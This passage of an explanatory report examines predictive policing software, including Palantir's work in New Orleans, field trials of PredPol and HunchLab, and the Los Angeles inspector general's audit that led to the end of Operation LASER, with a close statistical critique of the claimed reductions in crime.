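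Police used the list to pick people for CeaseFire, a programme that warned likely offenders they would face the full force of the law if they reoffended, and offered them help with work and education if they cooperated. The authorities followed through on the warnings more than on the help. Of the 308 people who attended meetings between October 2012 and March 2017, seven completed vocational training, nine completed paid work experience and none finished a high school qualification. Thirty-two found a job through the programme at some point, and fifty went back into custody. Prosecutors indicted 83 alleged gang members in 16 months.

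Murders fell in the first two years, and Carville said on the radio in January 2014 that the rate had dropped by about a third since the project started. Serpas thought the effect was already wearing off when he left in August 2014. The citywide fall coincided with CeaseFire, but the Central City neighbourhoods the programme targeted had no statistically significant decline from its start date. Nicholas Corsaro, a University of Cincinnati criminologist who helped evaluate CeaseFire, had also helped design the gang database that fed Palantir's system. Neither he nor his colleague Robin Engel knew that the police were using the database that way.

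That same month a Palantir marketing executive wrote to the Chicago police about the company's "proven outcomes" in reducing homicide in New Orleans. The company wanted $3 million, but Chicago, which already had its own list, did not buy. Palantir could be more careful when its reputation was at risk. In 2016 a New Orleans police analyst asked for numerical risk scores for individuals, and Courtney Bowman, a civil liberties engineer at the company, objected that scores had brought Chicago bad publicity and would put a "veneer of quantitative certainty" over human judgement.

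The agreement did not go through procurement because it was a donation, and it did not go to the council because the mayor of New Orleans controls police contracts. The council president, Jason Williams, the chair of its criminal justice committee, Susan Guidry, and several defence lawyers said they had not heard of it until Winston's reporting. Serpas said afterwards that the council and the public should have known.

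The city extended the agreement three times, the last time until 21 February 2018. Winston's investigation came out six days later, and within two weeks Landrieu's office announced that it would not renew the agreement.

### Oakland: a purchase that the police talked themselves out of

Oakland had most of the usual reasons to buy. Its police force was short of officers and money, and Tim Birch, its new head of research and planning, had come back impressed by PredPol from a national meeting of police chiefs in the autumn of 2014. In the January 2015 budget round, he persuaded the mayor, Libby Schaaf, to set aside $150,000 for two years of PredPol.

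Paul Figueroa, the assistant chief, had the office next door. He had grown up in Oakland and served 25 years in its police department. He expected the software to bring extra scrutiny to certain neighbourhoods and lose the department trust that it needed after several misconduct scandals. The two men argued about the software for months. A civil rights group also published an open letter to the city council asking for a public debate and independent research on whether the software worked, as Benbouzid describes.

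By April 2015 Birch had read more about the software, learned more about the city, and changed his mind. He thought residents would too easily see the forecasts as another form of racial profiling, and he worried that the forecasts would lead officers to stop even more Black and Hispanic people. He withdrew his request to the mayor, and Figueroa wrote "I told you so!" on a sheet of paper that Birch found on his office wall.

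Birch told Motherboard that predictive policing might well reduce crime further, but that the unintended consequences would do more damage and "it's just not worth it". He was willing to grant the first four of the five links that a buyer relies on, but rejected the last, that the harm is smaller than the gain.

Oakland never tried PredPol, so its refusal doesn't show how well the forecasts worked or whether they would have caused the harm Birch feared. But he and Figueroa had asked how the forecasts would affect the department's standing in the neighbourhoods where officers were sent, a question missing from the Fresno report. Birch later worked on a handcuffing policy intended to make officers think twice before using the cuffs, because people on the street would be watching.

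## Did it predict or prevent crime when it was tested?

Researchers ran four field trials of crime forecasts between 2011 and 2018, and journalists later checked forecasts for a small New Jersey city against the city's crime reports. Some of the results look good and some look terrible, partly because the researchers compared different things.

Extra patrols may reduce crime in a hot spot even if the software that chose the spot is no better than a simple map. To test the patrols, researchers pick a set of risky places and send extra officers to only some of them. To test the software, they have to compare the same patrols in places chosen by the program and places chosen by an ordinary map. A department deciding whether to buy the software needs the second test, because it can send officers to hot spots without buying anything.

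### The founders' trial in Los Angeles and Kent

PredPol's founders and their colleagues ran the best-known test between November 2011 and April 2013. Five of the seven people who wrote the 2015 paper on it held PredPol stock, and the other two worked for the participating police forces. The US National Science Foundation and the research offices of the Air Force, Army and Navy funded the work.

Mohler and colleagues measured accuracy using boxes to which the police had sent nobody. The software and a police crime analyst each marked 20 boxes on a map for every 12-hour shift. In Maidstone and Sevenoaks, the two Kent districts, officers saw neither map during the 58-day test. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, a random draw each day decided which map officers received, and the researchers scored the other one, which gave them 117 days of results for each method. Afterwards they calculated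 how well a simple count of the past seven days' crimes would have performed.

| Share of crimes inside the 20 boxes | Software | Analyst | Map of the past week | Random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Southwest Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

The software predicted crime better than the analysts in all three places, and luck is unlikely to explain that. But the analysts were easy to beat. The Kent analyst spent three to four hours a day studying known offenders and recent crimes, and the Los Angeles analysts spent up to two hours a day on crime maps, yet simply counting the previous week's crimes did about as well as any of them. Between 8 and 19 percent of the boxes that analysts chose were in places that had no crime during the trial.

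The software predicted 1.6 to 2 times as much crime as the weekly map, though a map of the past year's crime would have been harder to beat. The software also saved each department several hours of analysts' time a day, whichever map is the right comparison.

The field trial ran for a total of 510 days in three Los Angeles police divisions, Southwest, Foothill and North Hollywood. Every day, the software and an analyst each produced a map, and officers received one of the two at random. The printed maps looked identical, and neither officers nor commanders knew that there were two sources. Officers were told to use their spare time to "get in the box" marked on the map, but could choose their own tactics. On days when they used the software's map, 4.2 percent of crimes fell inside its boxes, nearly twice the 2.2 percent that fell inside the analysts' boxes on the other days.

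### Where the 7.4 percent came from

The trial's most quoted result is that patrols using the software reduced crime by 7.4 percent. Mohler and colleagues derived it like this:

1. For each day, they recorded how many burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars happened in the whole division, and how many minutes officers spent inside the boxes.
2. They fitted a straight line to the software days. It sloped downwards, by about one crime for every 1,000 minutes of patrol.
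3. Officers spent an average of 31 minutes a day in each box, or about 620 minutes across all 20. At that level the line implies about 0.6 fewer crimes a day, which the researchers put at 4.3 a week.
4. They extended the line back to zero minutes to estimate how much crime an average division would have with no patrol in the boxes. The answer was about 58 a week, and 4.3 is 7.4 percent of that.

So the 7.4 percent compares an average day with a hypothetical day when no officers visited a box. It does not compare the software with the analysts, although a reader who knows the trial was randomised would probably assume it does.

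The experiment randomized which map officers got, but not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers went when they had time, and they had less of it on days with many burglaries because they were busy answering calls. Patrol time would therefore be lower when crime was higher even if the patrols prevented nothing, and the researchers could not tell this apart from deterrence.

The line for the analysts' days also sloped downwards, about half as steeply, but the slope was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The researchers reported an effect for the software and no significant effect for the analysts. This doesn't show that the software did better, because the gap between the two slopes, about 0.0005 crimes per minute, is smaller than its standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 0.0007.

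Because days were randomly assigned to the software or the analyst, there is also a simpler comparison, of total crime on the two sets of days. Foothill had 346 crimes on 62 software days and 347 on 62 analyst days. Southwest had 981 on 117 software days and 986 on 117 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 crimes a day with the software's map and 8.9 with the analyst's. Overall, the software days had about 1 percent less crime, while chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 3 percent in either direction. The trial was too small to confirm or rule out a real advantage of 4 percent for the software, which is roughly what the two slopes imply.

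The 7.4 percent reduction in crime is also hard to reconcile with the accuracy results. In Southwest, the software's boxes contained 4.7 percent of crime when nobody patrolled them. Preventing all of those crimes would not have reduced the division's total by 7.4 percent, so the patrols would have needed a large effect on the surrounding streets. Mohler and colleagues suggest that an offender who sees a police car may stay in for hours. That is possible, but if patrols had such a strong effect, crime inside the boxes should have fallen steeply. The boxes' share fell from 4.7 to 3.9 percent, a difference of about eight crimes, which could easily be due to chance.

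The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy at George Mason University, which grades policing studies for police chiefs, rates this study "very rigorous" and "effective" in its *Micro Places* entry. The study's design supports the first rating, but the second relies on the part of the analysis that randomization did not protect against bias.

### Shreveport: two kinds of map

In 2012 the police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran the trial most relevant to a department considering buying the software. The National Institute of Justice paid for both the programme and its evaluation. Priscillia Hunt, Jessica Saunders and John Hollywood evaluated it for RAND and published their results in 2014.

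The researchers matched six police districts on their crime trends, and three of them, chosen at random, got forecast maps. Shreveport's analysts used a model they had built to estimate the chance that each 400-foot cell would have a property crime in the next month. They coloured cells orange if the chance was 40 to 60 percent and red if higher. The other three districts used ordinary maps of recent crime. Both groups had overtime money for special operations against property crime, so in principle the map was the only difference.

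RAND found no statistically significant difference in crime between the two groups, although Shreveport's analysts had reported that their model captured more than half of future property crimes. A model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a programme will reduce crime.

The trial had two serious weaknesses. With only six districts and low, erratic crime counts, it could have detected only a very large effect. The districts that received forecast maps also used them differently. Commanders were supposed to meet every month to agree on tactics, but they never did. One command, covering two districts, picked keen officers, kept them off routine calls and had them stop people for minor violations and ask about local burglaries. The other, covering one district, used officers who also answered calls and concentrated on drugs and truancy. The first command put in about 2,000 officer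 hours per district and the second about 1,200. Across the programme, effort fell by more than 60 percent from start to finish.

For the first four months, property crime in the more enthusiastic command's two districts was 35 percent lower than in their matched districts, a statistically significant difference. The difference disappeared when patrol hours fell sharply. This is the most encouraging result in the evaluation, but it comes from an analysis of part of the data, done after the main comparison had failed to show an effect. Even if it is real, it is better evidence for the officers' work than for the map, because the second command had the same kind of map and no detectable fall in crime.

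Hunt and colleagues thought the forecasts might have added too little to what commanders already knew. The predicted cells changed so little that the analysts decided to run the model monthly instead of weekly, and officers asked for recent arrests and street interviews to be added to the maps. The forecast districts spent 6 to 10 percent less on their operations than the others, a saving of $13,000 to $20,000. But the forecasts can be credited with that saving only if those districts would otherwise have spent as much as the others.

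*Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* is a summary of the trial by its funder, the National Institute of Justice. Among other improvements, it suggests that future researchers check whether forecast maps and hot spot maps send officers to different places, since otherwise there is no difference to test.

### Philadelphia: one car and three city blocks

*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) gives the full account of the trial in which marked police cars were associated with 31 percent less property crime. The National Institute of Justice also funded this trial. Some of the paper's authors worked for the police, but none had a financial interest in HunchLab, the software they used.

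The Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment randomly assigned 20 of the city's 22 police districts to four groups of five. One group used marked cars, one used unmarked cars, one only told officers the forecasts at roll call, and one continued its usual policing without the software. The cars did little except patrol the forecast areas, which were three cells of 500 by 500 feet that HunchLab chose in each district each day. The property crime phase ran on day shifts from June to August 2015. The districts were then randomly assigned again for the violent crime phase, which ran on evening shifts from November 2015 to January 2016.

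The margin of error on the 31 percent figure runs from a 73 percent fall to a 78 percent rise. In the eight hours after the marked cars left, property crime was about 40 percent less likely, which might mean that the deterrent effect lasted, but that result was not statistically significant either. Violent crime was higher in the districts with marked cars and in those where officers only heard the forecasts, but the numbers were so small that the researchers advise drawing no conclusions from them.

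The main problem was that crime was scarce. In the districts without the software, about 40 percent of day shifts passed without a reported property crime. The design still required HunchLab to name three cells. The researchers also let the program shuffle its top choices slightly, because officers in another city had grown bored of going to the same corner every day. Both rules made the forecasts worse.

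Even so, the forecasts beat chance. In the districts where police never saw them, 68 of 489 property crimes, or 14 percent, happened in or next to the chosen cells, about twice what random choice would achieve for an area that averaged 7 percent of each district. But Ratcliffe and colleagues were studying what police should do once they have a forecast. Their control districts policed as usual, and they did not compare HunchLab with an ordinary hot spot map. If the marked cars did reduce property crime, they might have done as well in places that a sergeant picked.

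The cars had no tracking devices, so researchers rode along on 101 shifts to see what the officers did. Most of the cars were in the target areas for less than half of the eight-hour shift. Arrests and breakdowns took some of them away. A department that bought the software would probably see something similar, so this weakens the test only as a measure of what perfect patrols could do.

### Pittsburgh: patrols on foot

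The trial with the clearest fall in crime took place in Pittsburgh from November 2017 to November 2018. The Richard King Mellon Foundation paid for it, and Fitzpatrick and colleagues tested forecasts they had designed themselves.

Each week the researchers picked 36 hot spots, half chronic and half temporary, which covered 0.5 percent of the city. They had split each of the six police zones into halves with similar histories of violence. A random draw decided which half would get patrols first, and the halves then alternated weekly. Police were not shown the hot spots in the other half, which served as the comparison. Officers patrolled during quiet periods in their shifts, for about 35 minutes a day per hot spot, close to the 31 minutes in Los Angeles.

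The patrolled hot spots had 24 fewer serious violent crimes than the unpatrolled ones over the year, a 25 percent reduction. Crime did not move to nearby areas; if anything, it fell slightly there. Officers made four arrests during or just after more than 24,000 patrols. The researchers had asked officers to talk to residents and avoid aggressive enforcement, and warn that harsher policing could do harm. Only foot patrols had a measurable effect on violent crime, which casts doubt on the practice in many departments of sending cars to boxes.

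The unpatrolled hot spots had about 95 serious violent crimes and the patrolled ones about 71. If crimes were independent of one another, chance would typically produce a gap of about 13 between groups of that size, so a gap of 24 is suggestive but too small to support a firm conclusion on its own. The researchers got stronger statistical results by counting the patrols at each hot spot, but this raises the same worry as in Los Angeles, because nobody assigned the number of patrols at random. They checked whether officers had favoured or avoided the more violent places and found no sign of it.

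Of the 24 crimes, 19 were at chronic hot spots, which the researchers chose by averaging each cell's violent crime over the previous 12 months. An analyst could do this with a spreadsheet. The other five were at temporary hot spots, which a neural network chose. The network's advantage was that it spread patrols more widely. Over the year, its choices covered 9 percent of the city, compared with 1.8 percent for the chronic hot spots.

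Fitzpatrick and colleagues also included an aftershock (or "self-exciting") model, the type PredPol used, among the ten methods they compared on past data. It was one of the two worst performers in the range that police could realistically patrol. The study forecast serious violence, which is rarer than burglary and may follow different patterns, and it used the 2011 form of the model. Still, it compared an aftershock model with a full year's average, which PredPol's customers never had the chance to see, and the average performed better.

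### Plainfield: 23,631 forecasts

Police in Plainfield, New Jersey, bought PredPol but said they never used it to direct patrols. This made the city a good place to test the forecasts, because officers could not have deterred many of the predicted crimes. The Markup, a non-profit news organisation, examined 23,631 forecasts from February to December 2018, after excluding 129 where records showed an officer in the forecast area. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, in the predicted place and during the predicted shift.

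The overall match rate was below half a percent. Judging whether that is as bad as it sounds requires a base rate, which can be roughly estimated from the published counts.

Robbery and aggravated assault are the clearest case. The Markup counted 5,722 unpatrolled forecasts of these crimes in Plainfield, of which 32, or 0.56 percent, matched a crime. To allow for imprecise addresses, the reporters counted any crime within a 600-foot square as a match. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or about 465 such squares. It had 139 of these crimes in 297 days, or 0.47 a day, and each forecast lasted for a shift of 11 hours and 15 minutes, just under half a day. A square chosen at random would therefore match a crime about 0.05 percent of the time, so the software did about 12 times better than chance.

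The software did much worse at predicting burglary. It made 10,141 burglary forecasts and correctly predicted 8 of the 116 burglaries. Squares chosen at random would have predicted about four, so the difference could be luck. Burglary forecasts are also hard to score, because victims often discover the burglary when they come home and cannot say when it happened. A correct forecast for the night shift would count as a miss if the police logged the burglary the next morning.

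The Markup concluded that the software was slightly better than throwing darts at a map. That seems right for burglary and too harsh for robbery and assault. But random guessing is an easy baseline to beat, because robberies cluster around the same few places year after year. Nobody has checked how well a map of Plainfield's 2017 robberies would have predicted those in 2018. Ana Lalley, the police chief in Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience. When her department complained, the company warned that the software might not work well in places with little crime.

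Forecasts 12 times better than chance would have been of little use to a Plainfield patrol officer. The few recorded visits to boxes lasted about 20 minutes on average, and visiting all 5,722 robbery and assault boxes for that long would have taken about 1,900 hours. Because each forecast covered more than 11 hours, an officer making those visits would have been present for about one of the crimes, though the visits might have deterred a few others. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor, told The Markup that the flaw was the timing. The software was supposed to put officers in the right place at the right time, he said, and an entire shift is far too long for that.

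Plainfield is one small city, and the analysis covers only crimes that people reported. The company did not respond to the findings. But Plainfield did not get an unusual number of forecasts. It got 80 a day, fewer than the median of 107 among the other 37 places whose forecasts The Markup had obtained. Niles, Illinois, with about half Plainfield's population, got 231 a day.

### Patrols, maps and the systematic reviews

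Sorting the tests by what the researchers compared makes the results look less contradictory.

| Test | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles field trial | Similar patrols, sent by analysts' maps | About 1% less crime, within the range of chance |
| Shreveport | Similar operations, sent by ordinary hot spot maps | No significant difference |
| Philadelphia | Usual policing | 31% less property crime with marked cars, not significant |
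| Pittsburgh | Usual policing at similar hot spots | 25% less serious violent crime, from foot patrols |
| Plainfield | Random boxes, with no patrols | About 12 times better than chance for robbery and assault, perhaps twice for burglary |

The two trials that compared one map with another found no clear difference in crime. The encouraging results came from comparing extra patrol with no extra patrol. Systematic reviews, which weigh all the studies researchers can find on a question, support these results.

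The newest, *Does hot spots policing have meaningful impacts on crime?* (2026), is a chapter in a book that Weisburd edited. Across the pooled studies, crime fell by an average of 16 percent. The chapter attributes the weaker effects reported in earlier reviews to their measure, which expressed each result in standard deviations instead of as a percentage change in crime. *Crime place policy and politics* (2024) covers 17 systematic reviews of efforts to prevent crime in particular places. Most of the methods worked, typically with modest to moderate effects, and they did not push much crime into nearby areas.

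Another 2024 review, *Can increasing preventive patrol in large geographic areas reduce crime?*, concludes that patrols are more effective when police target them more closely at specific places and times. This is the best argument for forecasting in any of the reviews, because a program that correctly predicted the hour as well as the street could help police do that. PredPol's boxes hardly moved from one day to the next, so they gave police little help with timing.

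Evidence for hot spot patrols was already strong when departments were buying the software. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) updated a review whose 2012 edition had found worthwhile reductions in crime in 80 percent of the schemes it covered. Vendors could truthfully tell a police chief that research supported sending officers to small, risky areas, but the chief could have done that without subscribing to the software.

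Reviews of the software itself have much less evidence to draw on. Lee, Bradford and Posch, of University College London, collected 161 articles for *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (2024) and sorted them by the strength of their evidence. Lee told the National Academies workshop that rigorous research, particularly randomised trials, could help establish whether the forecasts were valid. Meijer and Wessels ended their 2019 review, *Predictive Policing*, by urging researchers to run independent tests of the promised benefits and feared harms.

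A trial that counts crimes may never show whether the software prevents more crime than a simpler map, though, because the difference is so small. Southwest Los Angeles recorded about 3,070 of the target crimes a year. The software's boxes held 4.7 percent of them and the weekly map's boxes held 2.9 percent. If patrols cut crime in the boxes by 16 percent, as in the newest review, and had no effect elsewhere, the software would prevent about 23 crimes a year and the weekly map about 14. A map of the whole past year would probably narrow that gap of nine crimes.

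Researchers would need about two million crimes under each map to reliably detect a difference of nine in 3,070. If all 21 Los Angeles divisions recorded crimes at Southwest's rate, they would take about 60 years to record enough for both maps. Comparing the maps' accuracy is far easier. The Kent test took 58 days and didn't require any officer to change a patrol.

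## What did the auditors find in Los Angeles?

The Los Angeles Police Department used PredPol's boxes to target places and Operation LASER to target both places and people. In August 2018, when both programmes were about seven years old, the civilian Police Commission that oversees the department asked its inspector general, Mark Smith, to review them. The police had logged well over 100,000 hours in the targeted places that year, but Smith's staff could not tell whether those hours had reduced crime.

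### How LASER drew its zones

The Bureau of Justice Assistance, a branch of the US Justice Department, paid for most of LASER, giving Los Angeles $499,959 in 2009 and $400,000 in 2014. The grants required each police department to work with a research partner. Los Angeles chose Justice & Security Strategies, a firm led by Craig Uchida, and paid it about $413,000, nearly half of the total.

LASER stood for Los Angeles' Strategic Extraction and Restoration. In the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *The Los Angeles Smart Policing Initiative*, Uchida, his colleagues and the police compared the programme to laser surgery, in which a doctor removes a tumour with little damage to the surrounding tissue. Officers would "extract" violent offenders and leave everyone else alone. The department's terms "chronic" offenders and "dosage" fit the same medical comparison.

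The pilot began in September 2011 in the Newton division, which had about 150,000 residents and 44 active gangs. Analysts mapped six years of gun crimes, arrests and emergency calls, then marked five hot spots. Four were business streets, and the fifth was an anti-gang zone that the city had already drawn.

When the programme spread, analysts elsewhere did much the same. They coloured a map by the density of gun crime and drew a box around the worst cluster, favouring busy commercial streets. The division's commander could accept, reject or resize the box, which then stayed in place for at least nine months. Officers also picked "anchor points" inside the zones, such as liquor stores and parks that they linked to the crimes. LASER zones were therefore ordinary crime hot spots under a new name, drawn without a forecasting formula.

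### How people earned points

The list of people was the more unusual part. Analysts read arrest reports, crime reports and field interview cards, and picked out people who seemed to be involved in violence or guns. Each person then got a score:

- 5 points for being a gang member
- 5 points for being on parole or probation
- 5 points for any earlier arrest with a handgun
- 5 points for any violent crime on their record
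- 1 point for every "quality" police contact in the past two years

The 12 people with the most points in each division were labeled its chronic offenders. Officers got a bulletin on each one, with a photograph, an address and details of any cars. The approved version carried a warning that the person was not wanted and that the bulletin alone did not justify a stop. Officers could write to the person, knock on the door or check whether he was obeying his parole terms.

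The first four items could add up to at most 20 points. Newton's highest scorer had 31 points, so at least 11 came from police contacts. Everyone in the top ten had more than 25, so each had at least six points from contacts. Among people with a serious record, the ranking depended on how often officers had stopped them. No document defined a "quality" contact, although department staff told the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General that it meant one involving a gun.

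Officers were supposed to seek out the people on the list, and contact with officers could keep people on it. Dennis Kato, a deputy chief, told The Intercept (2018), "If they don't get stopped, they stop being on the list," and added that he did not think the system was ideal. Critics feared the same kind of feedback loop from patrol maps, but this one applied to individual people.

In 2017 the department changed the scoring to give 5 points for every violent arrest and every gun incident in the previous two years. That tied the score more closely to recent violence. But each division still had to name at least 12 people, so a division with only three very dangerous residents had to add nine who were less dangerous.

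### The claim that LASER cut murders by 56 percent

Justice & Security Strategies credited LASER with reducing murders in Newton by 56 percent, from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012, and reported that violent crime fell by 19 percent. If murders were independent, the totals for two such years would typically differ by about seven by chance, so luck alone would be unlikely to explain a fall of 20. But gang killings come in bursts, which makes large swings more common.

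Something may well have changed in Newton, but LASER is only one possible cause. The team had chosen the division partly because its recently promoted captain was keen on using data. A new and energetic captain might have reduced crime without a list.

The firm's first evaluation compared crime trends in Newton with those in 18 other divisions. After LASER began, Newton had about five fewer violent crimes a month than its earlier trend predicted. The fall in gun crime, the programme's main target, was not statistically significant. The evaluators wrote that the other divisions had no such declines and called this strong evidence that LASER was the cause. In a footnote, they acknowledged four similar falls elsewhere but dismissed them as statistical artefacts.

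A second study, *Operation LASER and the Effectiveness of Hotspot Patrol* (Uchida and Swatt, 2013), compared small districts inside Newton with districts in other divisions over the first ten months. Gun crime fell by a further 7.2 percent a month where police used both the list and the patrol zones, according to the Evidence-Based Policing Matrix's *Neighborhood* entry on the study. Where they used only the list, it fell by 2 percent, which was not statistically significant, according to the Matrix's *Individuals* entry.

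The list covered all of Newton, so no district had patrols without it, and the study could not show whether the list made the patrols more effective. Still, the gains came where officers did ordinary hot spot policing, which already had good evidence behind it. The list was the more controversial half of the programme and had no measurable effect alone, so a department that read the study closely might have dropped it and kept the patrols.

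Los Angeles expanded both programs. From 2015 to 2018 LASER grew from one division to 16 of the city's 21, and the other five were due to join in 2019. Slides hosted by Arizona State University list "measures dosage" as one reason for LASER's success. In 2018 the firm was still citing results from 2011 and 2012, and the inspector general knew of no later study.

### The 637 people in the database

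Smith's staff visited eight divisions that had used LASER for more than two years and found that each ran it differently. Five divisions put people on the list because officers had suggested them informally. Three of those calculated the points afterwards so they could enter the person in the database. Two divisions did not use points at all. Three included people who had been arrested only for property crimes. Four of the eight sent letters telling people they were on the list. Newton, where the programme had begun, gave the auditors only four bulletins and said no officers had received them.

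The inspector general acknowledged that some of these departures had good reasons. A division may have withheld bulletins from its officers because residents had complained. But the departures also meant that any assessment of the programme as a whole covered a mix of local practices.

The database held 637 people when the department stopped using it. Of these, 112 had no points, apparently because some divisions had never calculated them, so a zero was not evidence that a person was harmless. Only 255 people had a score broken down by category. The programme's materials described its targets as violent repeat offenders, but 44 percent of these 255 people had at most one arrest for violence, and about half had no gun arrest.

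The auditors also looked at how being on the list had affected people. About 30 percent had no follow-up entries. When officers recorded an attempt to find someone for a parole or probation check, they failed to find the person about 70 percent of the time. Arrests made up a third of the entries, but in most cases it was unclear whether the list had led to the arrest or an analyst had simply noted it. The auditors linked one complaint and one minor use of force to the programme.

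Those numbers suggest that many people on the list rarely met an officer because of it. They are weaker evidence that the list did no harm, since someone officers stopped because of a bulletin might not know he was on a list and so could not mention it in a complaint.

### Police cars parked in the zones

The department could produce a dosage figure for every LASER zone. The total for 2018 was 138,498 hours. The auditors broke the figure down by what the cars were doing:

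| What the car was doing | Hours in 2018 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Out of service | 70,975 | 51% |
| At the scene of a call | 26,540 | 19% |
| Stops and other work that officers started themselves | 9,365 | 7% |
| Coded as extra patrol | 1,276 | 1% |
| Everything else, including travel and missing codes | about 30,000 | 22% |

"Out of service" meant an empty parked car. The department counted these hours because even an empty police car can deter a thief, which is a fair argument for a car left on a shopping street. But three zones contained police buildings, and every car parked there added to the total. Up to a third of the year's dosage came from such cars.

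Excluding out-of-service hours, each zone got about 4.6 hours of police time a day, and officers spent much of that answering calls they would have answered anyway. They spent a little over half an hour per zone per day on work they started themselves. In the Newton pilot, officers had reported about eight extra hours a day across five hot spots, or more than an hour and a half per hot spot.

Violent crime fell by 5 percent inside the zones from 2017 to 2018 and by 4 percent in the rest of the same divisions. Seven divisions did better inside their zones than outside, and six did the same or worse. Even if the zones had 5,000 violent crimes a year, chance alone would typically move the yearly change by about two percentage points, more than the one-point gap.

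This is consistent with the claim about Newton. The Newton figure compares a year with LASER to a year mostly without it, whereas most of the divisions in the 2018 figures already had zones in 2017. Dosage across the city rose by only 5 percent between those two years. Even if patrols work well, 5 percent more of them would have an effect too small to detect.

### PredPol's thirty-second visits

By 2019 PredPol was available in every division, and the department used it only for car thefts and thefts from cars. The company provided the software free. The auditors downloaded PredPol's GPS records for January 2019 and found 24,247 visits to 1,359 boxes. Of these visits, 56 percent lasted 30 seconds or less, and about three-quarters lasted less than a minute. On most of them, officers were probably driving through on the way to somewhere else.

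A few boxes had unusually high visit counts. One had 458 visits in the month and another had 189, and both contained police buildings. The system also recorded five visits of more than ten hours, but the officers' own logs showed they were answering calls elsewhere.

Visits to the boxes totalled about 1,293 hours. That was two hours a day for each division, about a fifth of the time officers spent in the boxes during the founders' trial. Even by that trial's most favourable estimate of how much crime patrols prevent, two hours a day would have prevented only about one crime a week in each division.

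The department had a second record of the same patrols. Palantir's software added up the time between the codes that officers typed on entering and leaving a box. The two systems gave very different totals for 2018:

| Division | Palantir (codes typed by officers) | PredPol (GPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Devonshire | 3,877 hours | 901 hours |
| Harbor | 9 hours | 373 hours |

The first total would be too high if officers forgot to log out and too low if they never logged in. According to Palantir's figures, PredPol dosage across the city rose by 41 percent from 2017 to 2018, while crimes involving vehicles fell by 3 percent. But dosage might have risen because officers remembered to use the code more often. The auditors gave up on comparing patrol time with crime by division because they had no reliable data on patrol time.

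### Why the records could not settle the question

Even with better GPS data, the department would have struggled to measure PredPol's effect, because it used the software throughout the city and had no area without it for comparison. The founders' trial had avoided that problem by randomising the maps, but the department did not continue the practice.

The dosage figures also mixed patrol time with time that had nothing to do with the programme. If logged hours rise because more cars are parked at the station, crime will not respond, and patrols that do prevent crime will look less effective than they are. Time spent answering calls distorts the figures further, because a zone with more crime gets more calls and therefore more dosage. A programme that worked could then look as if it attracted crime. The inspector general found no clear pattern between dosage and violent crime, but with these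 records there might have been none even if the patrols worked.

The department had not settled what would count as success for the list. LASER's original aim was to arrest people and remove them from the area, but officers later sent letters meant to deter them. By August 2012, police had arrested 87 of the first 124 people with bulletins, which was a good result if the aim was removal but a poor one if it was deterrence. It is also unclear from the figure whether the list had picked out the right people or had led officers to arrest people they would otherwise have ignored.

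The auditors recommended that the department adopt written rules, let people find out whether they were on the list and appeal, and drop the minimum number of names. They also recommended that it draw zones that did not include police stations, publish figures regularly and have the programmes independently evaluated. They did not recommend closing either programme. Smith's office wrote that it was encouraged by how the department was already changing its approach.

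### The campaign behind the audit

The pressure to close the programmes came from outside the department. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition formed in 2011 to oppose suspicious activity reporting, in which police open intelligence files on people for innocent behaviour such as taking photographs, according to its *Organizing against and exposing LAPD’s use of data to criminalize communities*. It later campaigned against LASER and PredPol. In February 2018 it sued the department for records, and obtained the October 2017 checklist for analysts choosing chronic offenders.

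That May the coalition published a report based on the records, focus groups and a survey of 300 residents. Three-quarters of those surveyed said police had never stopped them, while 2 percent, or only six people, said police stopped them at least 11 times a week. The survey could not show whether LASER had anything to do with the stops. The checklist was stronger evidence because it was the department's own description of how the list worked.

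On 24 July 2018 the commission held a special meeting on data-driven policing, where the coalition and the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California spoke. The commission ordered the audit on 14 August. The coalition gave Commissioner Cynthia McClain-Hill much of the credit for both. Courthouse News noted that the audit did not cover suspicious activity reporting, the coalition's first target.

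That same month the department suspended the list and its database without announcing it. Jamie Garcia, an organiser with the coalition, told MuckRock that she learned of the suspension from the audit, seven months later. The department had stopped using the list before the auditors reported their findings, and the most likely cause was the hearing.

Garcia was also disappointed with the audit. She said it did not mention that residents had asked for it or address the effect on the rights of the people police had targeted. Her second complaint is partly justified, because the auditors counted visits, complaints and uses of force but did not report interviewing anyone on the list.

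### The end of LASER

Michel Moore had been police chief for less than a year when the audit came out in March 2019. He welcomed it and defended data-driven policing. On 5 April he wrote to the commission that the chronic offender list would end permanently. Four days later he told the commissioners that the bulletins' results were not good enough to justify continuing them, given the criticism and doubts about the fairness of the scoring, according to MyNewsLA.

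Moore wanted to keep the place-based programmes while his staff rewrote the rules. Commissioner Dale Bonner asked him, "Why not push the pause button?" Moore said losing PredPol would put officers at a disadvantage. Bonner compared fixing the programmes while still using them to repairing a car while driving it on the highway, according to Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools*.

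The next day, Moore and other senior officers ended the rest of LASER. "It was inconsistent. We're pulling back," the department's spokesman, Josh Rubenstein, told the press, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019). Although Moore had argued at the meeting that the data programmes had helped bring the lowest crime rates in years, the department closed LASER because it could not defend how it had run the programme.

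In ABC7's *LAPD drops program that sought to predict crime amid bias accusations*, Pete White of the Los Angeles Community Action Network objected to Moore calling the programme an experiment, on the grounds that the people it affected had not been taking part in one. It was barely an experiment in the scientific sense either, since nobody had set up a comparison after the Newton pilot.

### The end of PredPol

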